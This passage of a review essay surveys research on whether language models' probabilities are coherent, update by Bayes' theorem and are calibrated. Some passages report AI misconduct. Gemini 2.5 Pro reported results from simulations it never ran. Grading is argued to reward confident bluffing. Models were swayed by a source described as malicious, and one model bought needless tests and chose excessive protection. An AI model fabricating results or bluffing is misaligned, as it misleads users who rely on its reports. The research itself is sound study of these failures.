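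Even so, the rank correlation between coherence and accuracy across the 15 models was 0.91. Paleka and colleagues also found that coherence correlated with accuracy on their conditional-probability check, at 0.92 for market questions and 0.71 for questions based on news articles. For the denial check, the correlation was 0.60 for market questions and −0.36 for news questions. So some checks may help to identify good forecasters before the outcomes are known. But more capable models tend to be better at both arithmetic and forecasting, so making a given model more coherent need not make it more accurate.

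Paleka and colleagues tried to make GPT-4o-mini's forecasts more consistent. Their program asked the model a question and some logically related ones, adjusted the probabilities until they satisfied a consistency rule, and returned the adjusted answer to the original question. The forecasts became more consistent on that rule, but not reliably more accurate or more consistent on other rules.

This is compatible with the accuracy argument, which guarantees that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate, because the guaranteed gain can be tiny. Making the three stock forecasts above coherent lowers their total Brier penalty by about 0.0004, or roughly 0.0001 per forecast, when average scores in the study were around 0.2. The guarantee also applies only to the total, so the repair can make an individual forecast worse, and the user may have asked only for that one.

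### Should a language model be coherent?

People with contradictory beliefs are irrational, but the standards of rationality don't apply to a toaster. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) calls such things "arational" and argues that some language models, but not all, are arational.

They argue that a state is a belief only if being false makes it defective. There is nothing wrong, for example, with falsely imagining that one is a head chef. The internal states of a model trained only to predict text have the function of predicting text, so even if they represent the world, a false one is not defective if it improves the predictions. On this view, such a model has no beliefs and is not required to be coherent. Its training text comes from people who contradict one another, so a good model of the text may have to reproduce the contradictions.

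Developers then train chatbots further, often rewarding true answers. Hofweber and colleagues think this can give a model's internal states the new function of being true. Those states can then be beliefs, and coherence norms apply to them because of the accuracy argument, as they do to people's beliefs. They define a model's credence in a claim as its probability of assenting to the claim, divided by its combined probability of assenting or dissenting. This definition doesn't require the credences in a claim and its denial to sum to 1, so a model can violate the norm.

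They acknowledge that human raters reward answers the raters believe to be true, which aren't always true. They point out that a similar question arises about people, whose senses may connect them only to how things appear, and they leave both questions open. A more practical problem is that a chatbot has been through both kinds of training, so when it contradicts itself, we can't tell from its answers alone whether it is failing to aim at truth or successfully imitating its training text.

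Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, makes the conflict between the two aims precise. Suppose that half the training text comes from an author who asserts a claim and half from an author who denies it, each in a recognisable style. If a question's style points to the first author with 80% probability, a perfect text predictor will affirm the claim with probability 0.8. In the other style it will affirm it with probability 0.2. If the predictor traded bets at these probabilities, a bettor could buy a bet on the claim for 0.2, sell an identical one for 0.8 and keep 0.6 whether or not the claim is true. More training data won't close this gap, because the predictor is already right about the text. But the style in which a user happens to phrase a question is not evidence about the answer.

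Goldstein argues more generally, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, that any next-word predictor's forecasts are bound to be incoherent. People aren't ideally rational either, so the size of the incoherence still matters. The incoherence also matters to users, whether or not norms of rationality apply to the machine. If one dial on a dashboard shows 50 miles per hour and another shows 100 kilometres per hour, the driver needs to know that at least one is wrong, even though neither dial is irrational.

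### Incoherent beliefs or poor measurements?

Andrews and Sarkar accept that a model's answers may not match its beliefs, if it has any. A coherent believer would look incoherent if researchers measured its credences badly.

*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) provides the best evidence for this possibility. The researchers took 160 short texts, each with exactly one correct label out of three, and asked about each label whether it was the right one and whether it was not. They put these questions to TypeSafe's Jev, a model that outputs probabilities instead of text, and to the language model Qwen3.8-27B. For Qwen, they used both the probability of "yes" as the first token and a probability that the model stated in words. Each method produced 480 pairs of answers.

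| | Average distance of the pair's sum from 1 | Pairs with "yes" to both | Pairs with "no" to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 31 | 1 |
| Qwen, first token | 0.293 | 4 | 196 |
| Qwen, stated probability | 0.122 | 47 | 10 |

Qwen rejected both a statement and its denial in two-fifths of cases by one measure, but by the other it rarely did so and leaned slightly towards accepting both. The two measures can't both be accurate readings of one set of credences, so at least part of the incoherence must come from how it was measured. Jev did better, but its errors were still about five times what random variation between repeated calls would produce. When Li and colleagues asked about the three labels separately, its probabilities added up to 1.14 on average.

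Measuring the model's internal states instead doesn't remove the problem. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) used probes to read beliefs from activations and found that at most 0.206% of cases met all four of its coherence constraints. However, it counted any error above a hundred-millionth as a failure, so we can learn little from this figure about how incoherent the states were. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, identify conditions under which a model's reported probabilities cannot be the true beliefs of any rational agent. But these conditions don't distinguish a model that misreports rational beliefs from one that correctly reports irrational beliefs.

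The results also depend on whether the questions come in one conversation or several. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked three models for forecasts that should obey simple rules. For example, an event can't be more likely than something it implies. When they asked each question in a new chat, almost every model broke each rule in more than half of the scenarios. Within one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke a rule in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 in one out of 30. Andrews and Sarkar likewise found that GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence almost vanished when they asked about all 14 events in a single prompt.

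If a model's credences belong to a single conversation, as Chalmers suggests, then betting against answers from different conversations is like betting against different people. Suppose Ann thinks rain is 60% likely and Bob thinks it is 50% likely. A bookmaker can buy a bet on rain from Bob, sell it to Ann for more, and make a sure profit, though neither Ann nor Bob is incoherent. On this view, many of the Dutch books in these studies show disagreement between conversations rather than irrationality within any of them.

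This defence works less well for GPT-OSS-120B. The model nearly always gives the same answer to the same question, so each new conversation begins with much the same dispositions, and those dispositions are inconsistent with one another. Coherence within one chat also doesn't show that the model had a coherent view to begin with. Once it has written 0.6 for a claim, it can get 0.4 for the negation by subtraction. A person might reasonably repair her credences the same way, but the repaired figures depend on which question came first.

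The evidence shows that models often give incoherent answers, especially in separate chats, but not how incoherent their beliefs are. Incoherent answers are a problem for anyone who relies on them, however coherent the model's beliefs are. A patient who asks one chat whether her medicine interacts with grapefruit juice, and another whether the two are safe to combine, may get inconsistent probabilities.

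### Training against the bookmaker

In an earlier paper, *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposed using Dutch books to train models as well as to test them. A developer would invent events with known logical relations, ask the model for their probabilities, compute the largest sure loss and adjust the model to reduce it. The computation is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. It doesn't require knowing how the events turn out, so it works equally well for events ten years away. Andrews adds that the model should keep one role, such as weather forecaster, throughout each batch of questions, and that coherence can't be the only goal of training.

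Dragonevskiy's experiments show that giving too much weight to a consistency penalty can damage a model's reasoning. He trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, on factual questions while penalising it for two kinds of Dutch book, one using a claim and its denial and the other using the same claim in two question formats. On new material, the typical sure loss for claims and their denials fell from 0.237 to 0.003. But in two of the four runs, the model's performance on simple chains of inference fell to the level of guessing. Some of the damaged credences were 0.5 for every claim, while others were extreme and consistent with one another but had little to do with the truth.

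Dragonevskiy then added a Brier penalty on claims whose truth he knew. In ten new runs, the typical sure loss on denials averaged 0.0015, and the model answered 85% of new factual questions correctly, compared with 83% for models trained without either penalty. Eight of the ten runs met his standard for stability. The Brier penalty alone reduced the loss on denials by more than half, but it did not improve consistency between formats, which the Dutch book penalty did improve. With the same settings, a larger model of 7 billion parameters collapsed in one run out of four. It did not collapse in four small trials with other settings.

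These results support Andrews's view that the penalty is useful as a supplement. They also weaken its main appeal, since the training became reliable only with claims whose truth someone had already checked. Nobody has yet shown that the penalty works on the largest models or in open-ended conversation. If some of the incoherence comes from how researchers extract the probabilities, the penalty may improve a model's answers in the formats used for training but change little else.

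Andrews and Sarkar suggest instead rewarding models for thinking through related events before answering a question about one of them. GPT-OSS-120B was already almost perfectly coherent when it was given all 14 questions at once. A model that learned to consider the other 13 on its own might be as coherent when a user asks only one.

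## Do language models revise their probabilities as Bayes' theorem requires?

A person's credences can be coherent on both Monday and Tuesday even if they changed for no good reason in between. Conditionalization is meant to rule out such changes.

### What to expect of tomorrow's credence

Before the patient asks about grapefruit juice, her credence in an interaction is 0.2. She thinks there is a 26% chance that the chatbot will answer "yes", which would raise her credence to about 0.692, and a 74% chance that it will answer "no", which would lower it to about 0.027. Her expected credence after the answer is

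0.26 × 0.692 + 0.74 × 0.027 = 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.20,

which is her credence now. The same is true of anyone who plans to conditionalize. Statisticians call this the martingale property: today's credence equals the expected value of tomorrow's. The patient is certain to change her mind, and her credence will probably fall, but the likely small fall exactly balances the unlikely large rise.

Suppose instead that she would revise her credence after a "yes" but ignore a "no". Her credence would rise to 0.692 or stay at 0.2, and its expected value would be 0.18 + 0.148, or 0.328. She would expect to be more confident after the answer than she is now, although she hasn't learned anything yet.

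The martingale property is weaker than conditionalization. If the patient changed her probability by only half as much as she should after either answer, her expected change would still be zero. So a test for the property detects updates that are predictably biased in one direction, but not updates that are too small in both.

### Betting on a change of mind

A bookmaker who knows that the patient ignores every "no" can make money from her, using a method that goes back to the philosophers David Lewis and Paul Teller. Before she asks the chatbot her question, she sells the bookmaker a ticket for $20. The ticket pays $100 if the medicine interacts with grapefruit juice. She also buys a contract from the bookmaker that will pay whatever she thinks such a ticket is worth once she has read the answer. She expects that to be $32.80, so she pays $32.80. The contract then pays her about $69 after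 a "yes" or $20 after a "no", and she spends the money on an identical ticket from the bookmaker. The two tickets cancel out. She has received $20 and paid $32.80, so she has lost $12.80 whatever the chatbot answered and whether or not the medicine interacts.

Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, calculated how much a bookmaker can extract in this way. Let D be the total variation distance between someone's present predictions and her expected future predictions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. For the patient, D is 0.328 − 0.2, or 0.128. The largest sure loss, as a share of her initial wealth, is

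D / (1 + D),

or about 11%. The 1 + D comes from a rule that she must always have enough money to pay the most she could owe on everything she has sold. If she starts with $112.80, she can lose $12.80 and still cover the $100 ticket.

If her initial wealth is 1, no set of bets can guarantee her a loss greater than D / (1 + D). Each bet is fair by her credences when she makes it, so her sure loss, L, can come only from the gap between her present predictions and her expected future ones. That gap can add at most D times the spread between the best and worst payoffs on today's bets, and the rule about debts limits the spread to 1 − L. So L ≤ D × (1 − L), which rearranges to L ≤ D / (1 + D).

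The same inconsistency can mislead a program that chooses its own data by forecasting how much each possible measurement would reduce its uncertainty. One formula for this reduction subtracts the expected uncertainty after the measurement from the program's present uncertainty. Another subtracts the same quantity from the uncertainty in the program's expected future prediction. If the martingale property holds, both formulas always give the same answer.

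Reason and colleagues compared the formulas on eight approximate statistical models in 1,000 simulated environments. The formulas selected different data in 26% to 80% of decisions, depending on the model, and the one that starts from present uncertainty did worse on average. In a simpler experiment, a model using that formula learned less than it would have from random data, but the same model nearly matched an exact Bayesian when it used the other formula.

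The loss from a disagreement depended on the model's accuracy, not its incoherence. Two of the eight models were about equally incoherent, but a disagreement caused nearly nine times as much loss in one as in the other. Accurate models need not be coherent. TabPFN, a neural network for tables of data, made the best predictions on seven of eight real datasets, yet on the classification datasets it was far less coherent than an older method that was generally less accurate. None of these models was a chatbot, but the results suggest that neither accuracy nor coherence is a reliable measure of the other.

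### How far do language models move?

To test a language model's updating, researchers need to know how far it should move. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, took the standard from the model's own probabilities. In one example, a text about literature ends with "My favourite author is", and the researchers look up how probable the model finds "William Shakespeare" and "Jane Austen" as continuations. They insert a remark about preferring to read social observers and look again. Separately, they put each author's name first and look up the probability of the remark. According to Bayes' theorem,

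log-odds after the remark − log-odds before = log of the likelihood ratio,

where the odds are those of one author against the other.

Imran and colleagues measured both sides of this equation in 6,460 cases and called the correlation between them the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient. It ranged from 0.48 for a small version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, to 0.74 for a version of Qwen 2.5 with about 15 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Across all the models, the coefficient had a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of model size.

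However, a correlation does not measure how large the shifts are, so a model that always moved a third as far as it should would get a perfect score. Every model moved too little. For the models whose figures the researchers list, the average shift was between 30% and 48% of what the likelihood ratio required. Llama 3.1 8B, at 46%, would treat the patient's likelihood ratio of 9 as about 2.7 and raise its probability from 0.2 to 0.41 instead of 0.69. Even the largest models moved in the wrong direction in about a quarter of cases.

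An earlier study by Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2023) found no improvement in Bayesian consistency between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Imran and colleagues suggest that the results conflict because Fluri's team scored the size of the errors, which may penalise models that make more confident predictions. Imran and colleagues also used different models, which had completed only the first stage of training, text prediction. Their test may therefore reveal more about how well a model's expectations about text fit together than about its beliefs.

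In 2025, Kim and colleagues tested whether chatbots follow simpler rules, under which supporting evidence should raise confidence, opposing evidence should lower it, and irrelevant evidence should leave it unchanged. They gave GPT-4o 200 science questions with different kinds of passages and asked how confident it was in each answer.

| Passage supplied | Average stated confidence | Correct answers |
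|---|---|---|
| None | 0.925 | 73% |
| Correct explanation | 0.986 | 91.5% |
| Conflicting explanation | 0.875 | 67.5% |
| Explanation for a different question | 0.861 | 70% |

The correct explanations worked as they should, but irrelevant ones wrongly lowered confidence. Passages from unrelated subjects lowered it less, so the model may have treated passages on similar topics as relevant.

The results for conflicting passages are harder to interpret because the model rated its confidence in whatever answer it had just given, and a passage can change that answer. If a passage claims that animal cells get their energy from chloroplasts, a model that relies on it should switch from "mitochondria" to "chloroplasts" and become confident in the new answer. On mathematics problems, misleading explanations raised GPT-3.5's average confidence from 0.74 to 0.93 while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%.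 The model may have adopted wrong answers that the explanations supported, or it may have failed to respond to opposing evidence. A proper test would track the probability of one fixed answer throughout.

Kim and colleagues also varied the quality of the evidence, for example by attributing it to a reputable source or to an anonymous post. As in their test with faulty reasoning, the result depended on how they measured confidence. Better evidence raised confidence when they asked the model to state it or counted repeated answers, but not when they used token probabilities.

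### Learning from one's own answers

A model's own earlier answers are part of the text it reads, so they can change its later ones. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one continuous text. If the martingale property holds, the probability of each option may vary within a run, but its average over many runs should stay the same. Instead, the average drifted noticeably over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

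In 2024 Fabian Falck and colleagues found violations of the martingale property in artificial tasks, such as generating random numbers, and concluded that language models are not Bayesian in general. The newer experiment suggests that on ordinary questions the violation is largely temporary. But a steady average is necessary for the property, not sufficient, and the probabilities the model settles on need not be better. On a set of common-sense questions, Llama got 78% right when asked directly, but only 50% when the researchers took its answer from the long run of repetitions.

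Kim, Lee and their co-authors reduced the drift in two ways. One was to start the run with five answers that the model had given separately, which also brought accuracy back to 78%. The other was to fine-tune the model so that its early predictions matched its later ones. Neither method reliably made the probabilities match how often the answers were right. Among runs that started from five separate answers, fine-tuning improved this match on common-sense questions but worsened it on a general knowledge test.

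### Giving the model room to calculate

Filbry and colleagues tested whether models could update repeatedly as evidence accumulated. They invented families of proteins, each with its own typical properties, and experiments that gave noisy measurements of those properties. The model received the starting probabilities for eight families, all the relevant distributions and the results of up to six experiments, and had to estimate each family's probability. It also chose the experiments.

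When five open models had to answer without written reasoning, none updated accurately. The newer ones often identified the most likely family but gave it too much or too little probability. By the end, they gave the true family a probability at least 30 percentage points lower, on average, than a Bayesian program did when it chose its own experiments.

Filbry and colleagues then let three of the models reason in writing, and the models' probabilities came close to the exact answers. The best, Gemma 4 31B, identified proteins as well as the Bayesian program. The remaining mistakes were mostly slips in arithmetic. In a harder version, the probabilities had no exact formula, so the model needed to run a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for one, but without a way to run code it sometimes reported results from simulations it had never run. Once it could run Python, it wrote a working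 simulation and nearly matched the Bayesian program.

Whether the models could reason before answering explains much of the disagreement between studies. Imran and colleagues also found poor updating when they read off probabilities without letting the models reason. Filbry and colleagues compared the same models with and without reasoning, so the improvement with reasoning must come from the extra calculation rather than from differences between models.

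The results also depend on the task. The models in the protein task received every likelihood, so their success shows that they can apply Bayes' theorem, but not that they can judge how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim. In a second task, the game Twenty Questions, models had to supply the likelihoods themselves, such as how probable a "yes" to "Does it swim?" would be if the animal were an otter. The researchers checked each model's probabilities against its own likelihoods. Reasoning helped here too, but even Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for only about ten questions.

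### Which beliefs give way?

Two people may both have a credence of 0.5 that a coin will land heads, one because she has tossed it a thousand times and the other because she knows nothing about it. After ten heads in a row, the second should raise her credence much more than the first. So we can't tell from a single probability how firmly someone holds a belief.

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* measures this firmness by adapting an idea of the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb, who holds that a belief should survive the supposition of anything else one doesn't disbelieve. The stability of a believed claim P is

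the share of claims x, among those the model does not disbelieve, for which P(P given x) stays above the threshold for belief.

A model might believe that Oslo is in Norway without having ruled out Sweden. Supposing that Oslo is in Sweden would then undermine the belief, which makes it less stable. The researchers estimated these conditional probabilities by applying probes to sentences of the form "Given x, P". They tested 12 models on the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Average stability was typically 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for words.

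They then paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stabilities, and had a simulated user challenge each belief three times. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, the less stable beliefs moved more on average. But most of the differences were small, and in 24 combinations the 95% confidence interval included zero, so the evidence that stability predicts how a belief responds to pressure is suggestive but not strong. Stability is also not always good, since a model should give up a false belief when someone shows it the error. The challenges expressed disagreement without providing evidence that would make clear how far the model should move.

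### Training a model to update

Researchers have also trained models to imitate a Bayesian. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, studied versions of Gemma 2 9B that Linlu Qiu and colleagues had trained to recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and is then told which one the user preferred. From these choices it can infer how much the user cares about price, duration, departure time and number of stops. One version was trained on the flights users actually preferred, and the other on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian program, which uses only the user's earlier choices and is therefore sometimes wrong.

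The version that learned from the Bayesian program agreed with that program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version that learned from the right answers and about a third for the original model. Even the program's wrong guesses can be useful for training, because they reflect what the evidence supports, and in the early rounds the evidence was not enough to determine the right answer. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because only the first version was trained to agree with the program.

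Tsvilodub and colleagues got more informative results by examining the network's internals. They used probes to read each version's beliefs about the user's preferences, then used the standard formula to choose the flight with the highest expected value given those beliefs. This raised agreement with the Bayesian program only from 84% to 86% for the version trained on Bayesian recommendations, so that version was already making nearly full use of the beliefs the probes could find. Agreement rose from 69% to 78% for the version trained on right answers, so that version held useful information that it wasn't using.

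They also overwrote part of each network's activations with a pattern representing a particular preference, such as a dislike of high prices. They then checked whether the network's recommendations changed when the Bayesian program's would have, and stayed the same when the program's would have. With the two kinds of case weighted equally, the version trained on Bayesian advice did so 77% of the time and the other version 52%, which is close to chance. The edit had to cover eight layers of the network and 33 tokens to work, which suggests that the network doesn't store the belief in any one place.

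The trained model is still not an ideal Bayesian. Most of its remaining errors seem to come from inaccurate beliefs about the user rather than from how it uses those beliefs. The evidence comes from a single task, so we don't know whether a model that has learned to infer preferences about flights updates any better on medical questions. Filbry and colleagues' models did well without special training when they could reason at length, so this kind of training is presumably most useful when a model has to answer immediately.

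### The model as a hearer

When a language model reads a user's opinion or another system's report, how far it revises its probabilities should depend on how reliable the source is, as it should for the patient reading the chatbot's answer. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave three small models multiple-choice questions with four options, adding a hint such as "My dog thinks the answer is (B)". In other versions, the opinion came from a professor or a friend. For each of 800 questions per model, they collected hundreds of answers with and without the hint.

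The models' responses had roughly the form that Bayes' theorem requires. If a hint has a fixed likelihood ratio, it should add the same amount to the log-odds of the suggested option however probable that option was initially, and leave the relative probabilities of the other options unchanged. On average, the models' responses approximately fit this pattern, except near probabilities of 0 and 1. The size of the responses was less sensible. Professors influenced the models more than dogs did, but friends had only about as much influence as dogs. In two of the models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, a dog's opinion typically multiplied the odds of the suggested answer by more than seven.

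Guo and colleagues then told these two models how accurate the source was. If a source is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random, the likelihood ratio for the option it names is

r ÷ ((1 − r) / 3) = 3r / (1 − r).

At 25% accuracy, which is chance, the ratio is 1 and the hint should have no effect. At 0%, the model should rule out the suggested option. But on average, both models gave the suggested option more probability after the hint at both levels. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have multiplied the hint's effect on the odds by 361, but the actual factor was about 4 for Qwen and 1.5 for Gemma.

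The models might have discounted the stated accuracy, since a sensible reader told that a source is always wrong may wonder why anyone would pass on its opinion. But they also moved slightly towards options suggested by "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", and the odds of those options typically rose by about half. When the models read that a professor thought the answer was not B, the probability they gave B fell sharply. So they apparently responded to explicit rejection but failed to infer rejection from the source's record.

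Training may be responsible. Guo and colleagues trained a small network on an artificial task with an informative source and an uninformative one, then rewarded it for choosing whatever either source suggested. Afterwards, even the uninformative source influenced the network substantially. They couldn't check whether something similar had happened to Qwen and Gemma because they didn't have the intermediate versions from training. They also couldn't afford the many thousands of runs needed to test much larger models.

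Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, tested seven more capable models on a different problem, deciding what to do about an unreliable partner. In each of 324 scenarios, the model makes three decisions in turn, such as whether to delegate a job, check the work or take over. The instructions give the partner's chances of success and the cost of every action, so Chu and Huang could calculate the best choice at each step. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three steps in 96.9% of scenarios. The others ranged from 56.5% for Qwen3.8 27B to 81.5% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

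Many of the errors occurred even though the model had noticed the evidence. Chu and Huang wrote 36 pairs of cases with different histories or rules, and in most pairs the best decision differed between the two cases. Claude Sonnet 5 changed or kept its decision appropriately in all 36 pairs, but chose the best action in both cases in only 86% of them. For instance, after a partner succeeded, it moved to a more protective contract when the basic one was best, and after a failure it chose an even more protective one. It responded to the partner's record but consistently chose too much protection.

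All the models except GPT-5.6 Sol also bought tests they didn't need. In one scenario, all six bought a test that cost 0.30 and reduced expected later losses by only 0.046. In 32 scenarios where the best first move was not to test, the seven models together bought 108 tests. Of these, 61 would have been useless even if free, because no result could have led to a better decision later.

Some models overlooked evidence they could have got from the work itself. In 15 scenarios, accepting a slightly higher cost at first was worthwhile because it would show how good a partner was. For example, an agent might follow one adviser's route instead of reserving two routes and learning only that at least one worked. GPT-5.6 Sol made the better choice in all 15 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 5 in one and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none. Yet Sonnet bought a separate audit in all seven matched scenarios where the audit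 provided the same information.

These results are compatible with those of Guo and colleagues, because the models here were larger and their instructions laid out every consequence. A model that can calculate the best response to a partner with known success rates may still give too much weight to a user's passing remark. Nobody has yet run the test with declared accuracies on the largest models.

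Chu and Huang also gave the models the exact probabilities that a Bayesian would have reached about the partner, so the models only had to choose an action. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of its eight errors but made five new ones, and GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six but made three new ones. Having the right credences was not enough to make these models rely on a partner to the right degree.

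## Does a model's stated confidence match how often it is right?

A model that calculates correctly from the probabilities in its prompt may still be too confident or not confident enough in its own answers. Researchers test for this by comparing its confidence with how often it is right.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved mathematical conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. The model then attempted them all. The researchers set aside eight that had already been solved and five that were badly stated. Of the other 87, the model settled nine.

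| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 | 0.048 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 | 0.053 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 | 0.176 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 | 0.375 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.000 |

The usual summary of such a table is the expected calibration error. It is the average gap between the stated probability and the share solved, with each band weighted by its number of problems:

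(42 × 0.477 + 19 × 0.568 + 17 × 0.548 + 8 × 0.450 + 1 × 0.900) / 87 = 0.513.

A perfectly calibrated model would score 0. The score depends partly on how wide the bands are, because overconfidence and underconfidence within a band cancel out.

A forecaster who gave every problem a probability of 9/87 would have had no calibration error and a Brier score of 0.093, far better than the model's 0.351. But her forecasts would have been useless to a mathematician deciding which problem to try, while the model's would have helped a little. The model's AUROC was 0.714, where guessing scores 0.5. This is the chance that the model gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen solved problem than to a randomly chosen unsolved one, counting ties as half. The model solved 24% of the 17 problems it rated at 0.75 or above, compared with 7% of the rest.

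Some overconfidence was likely in this test even if the model's estimates were right on average, because anyone who picks the problems that look easiest will tend to pick ones whose difficulty they have underestimated. This selection effect can hardly explain a gap of 51 percentage points, though. The model was also predicting whether it would find a solution, which is different from judging an answer it has already given.

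### How training changes calibration

In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic asked language models to propose an answer and then label it true or false. For large models, the probability they gave the token "True" matched the share of correct answers fairly well. The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would be right. These predictions worked on familiar kinds of question but were less well calibrated on new ones.

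A year later OpenAI published calibration charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model was well calibrated after the first stage of training but noticeably worse after reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why the first stage favours calibration. Suppose a model gives too little probability to the texts it considers likely. Multiplying all those probabilities by the same factor, and shrinking the others to compensate, would then reduce its training penalty. If such a simple adjustment still helps, training is incomplete. Reinforcement learning uses a different penalty, so the argument doesn't apply there.

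### How well calibrated are recent models?

Token probabilities can predict whether a model's answer is correct better than the confidence it states. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, gave multiple-choice questions to four models that answered without written reasoning. The AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was between 0.62 and 0.80 for token probabilities and between 0.51 and 0.68 for stated confidence. In models that reason before answering, token probabilities had no consistent advantage.

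Kumaran then showed each model its answer and asked it either to pass the answer on to a user or to reply "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness. The median difference in AUROC was 0.20 for stated numbers and 0.02 for token probabilities. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mostly reflects readiness to commit to an answer. It could still be a credence, since people also act on their credences, including the mistaken ones. But the result shows that a number can predict what a model will do, as Smolin and Wilder found, without being much of a guide to whether the model is right.

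*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2025 or earlier on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were correct 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people are. This may be because their confidence falls less than their accuracy as questions get harder. For example, if a harder test lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points and confidence by 10, overconfidence grows by 20.

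To vary difficulty without changing the subject, Michael and colleagues asked models to guess the age at which a person of a given sex and current age would die. The models also stated the probability that their guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, which the researchers could check against official life tables. On average, the models gave a 34% probability that their guess was within one year, when the true probability was about 10%. Across all the questions, models built for reasoning had an average calibration error of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the others.

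ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 newer models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing among the four options and always stating 25%. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

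One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, had a Brier score of 0.105, about the same as the best models. The Brier score also improves when more answers are right, and the volunteer was right about 70% of the time, compared with 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If each had stated their overall accuracy as their confidence in every answer, Gemini would have scored 0.143 and the volunteer over 0.2. The volunteer therefore improved their score much more than Gemini did by stating lower confidence in the answers that were more likely to be wrong.

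### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, which are all wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

They trace such errors to both stages of training. No pattern connects people's names to their birthdays, so a model can only learn each date separately. The share of facts that appear exactly once in a sample estimates the chance that the next fact one meets will be missing from the sample, a statistical result that goes back to Alan Turing. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, one should expect a model trained only to predict text to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The model could avoid these errors by writing "I don't know", but then its output would no longer match its training text.

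Later training could teach the model to say when it doesn't know. However, most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has credence p in its best guess, its expected score is p points for guessing and zero for abstaining, so guessing gives the higher expected score even when p is 0.01. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined used this grading, and developers compete on the results.

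Their remedy is to deduct t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer and to tell the model the value of t. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model with a credence of 0.7 expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points for answering and should abstain, while one with a credence of 0.8 expects 0.2 points and should answer. This is the threshold for outright belief, W / (R + W), with a right answer worth 1 and a wrong one costing 3.

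The argument shows that ordinary grading rewards bluffing, but not how much of the bluffing in today's models is caused by that grading. And penalizing wrong answers only helps a model that has some idea of when it is likely to be wrong, because a model with a credence of 0.9 in a false answer should still give that answer.

Some tests now penalise errors. In one, run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, a wrong answer cancels out a right one and declining leaves the score unchanged, which corresponds to t = 0.5. Claude Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly, 79%. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest "hallucination rate", 4%, meaning that when they don't give the right answer, they nearly always decline. But a model that knows little can also keep this rate low by declining often. The next lowest rate, 8%, belongs to a model with only 1.7 billion parameters.

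Developers can also build the penalty into training. *CALIBER* (2026) describes a method by Mehul Damani and colleagues that adds a Brier score to the usual reward for correct answers. In its simplest form, a model that states confidence q receives

1 − (q − 1)² if it is right, and −q² if it is wrong.

A model with credence p in its answer does best by stating confidence q = p, which gives it an expected reward of p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer it thinks most likely. The Brier score alone would not ensure this, because a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues reported in 2025 that their method greatly improved calibration without reducing accuracy, including on kinds of questions the model had not been trained on. Training on correctness alone made calibration worse.

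### What users think the model knows
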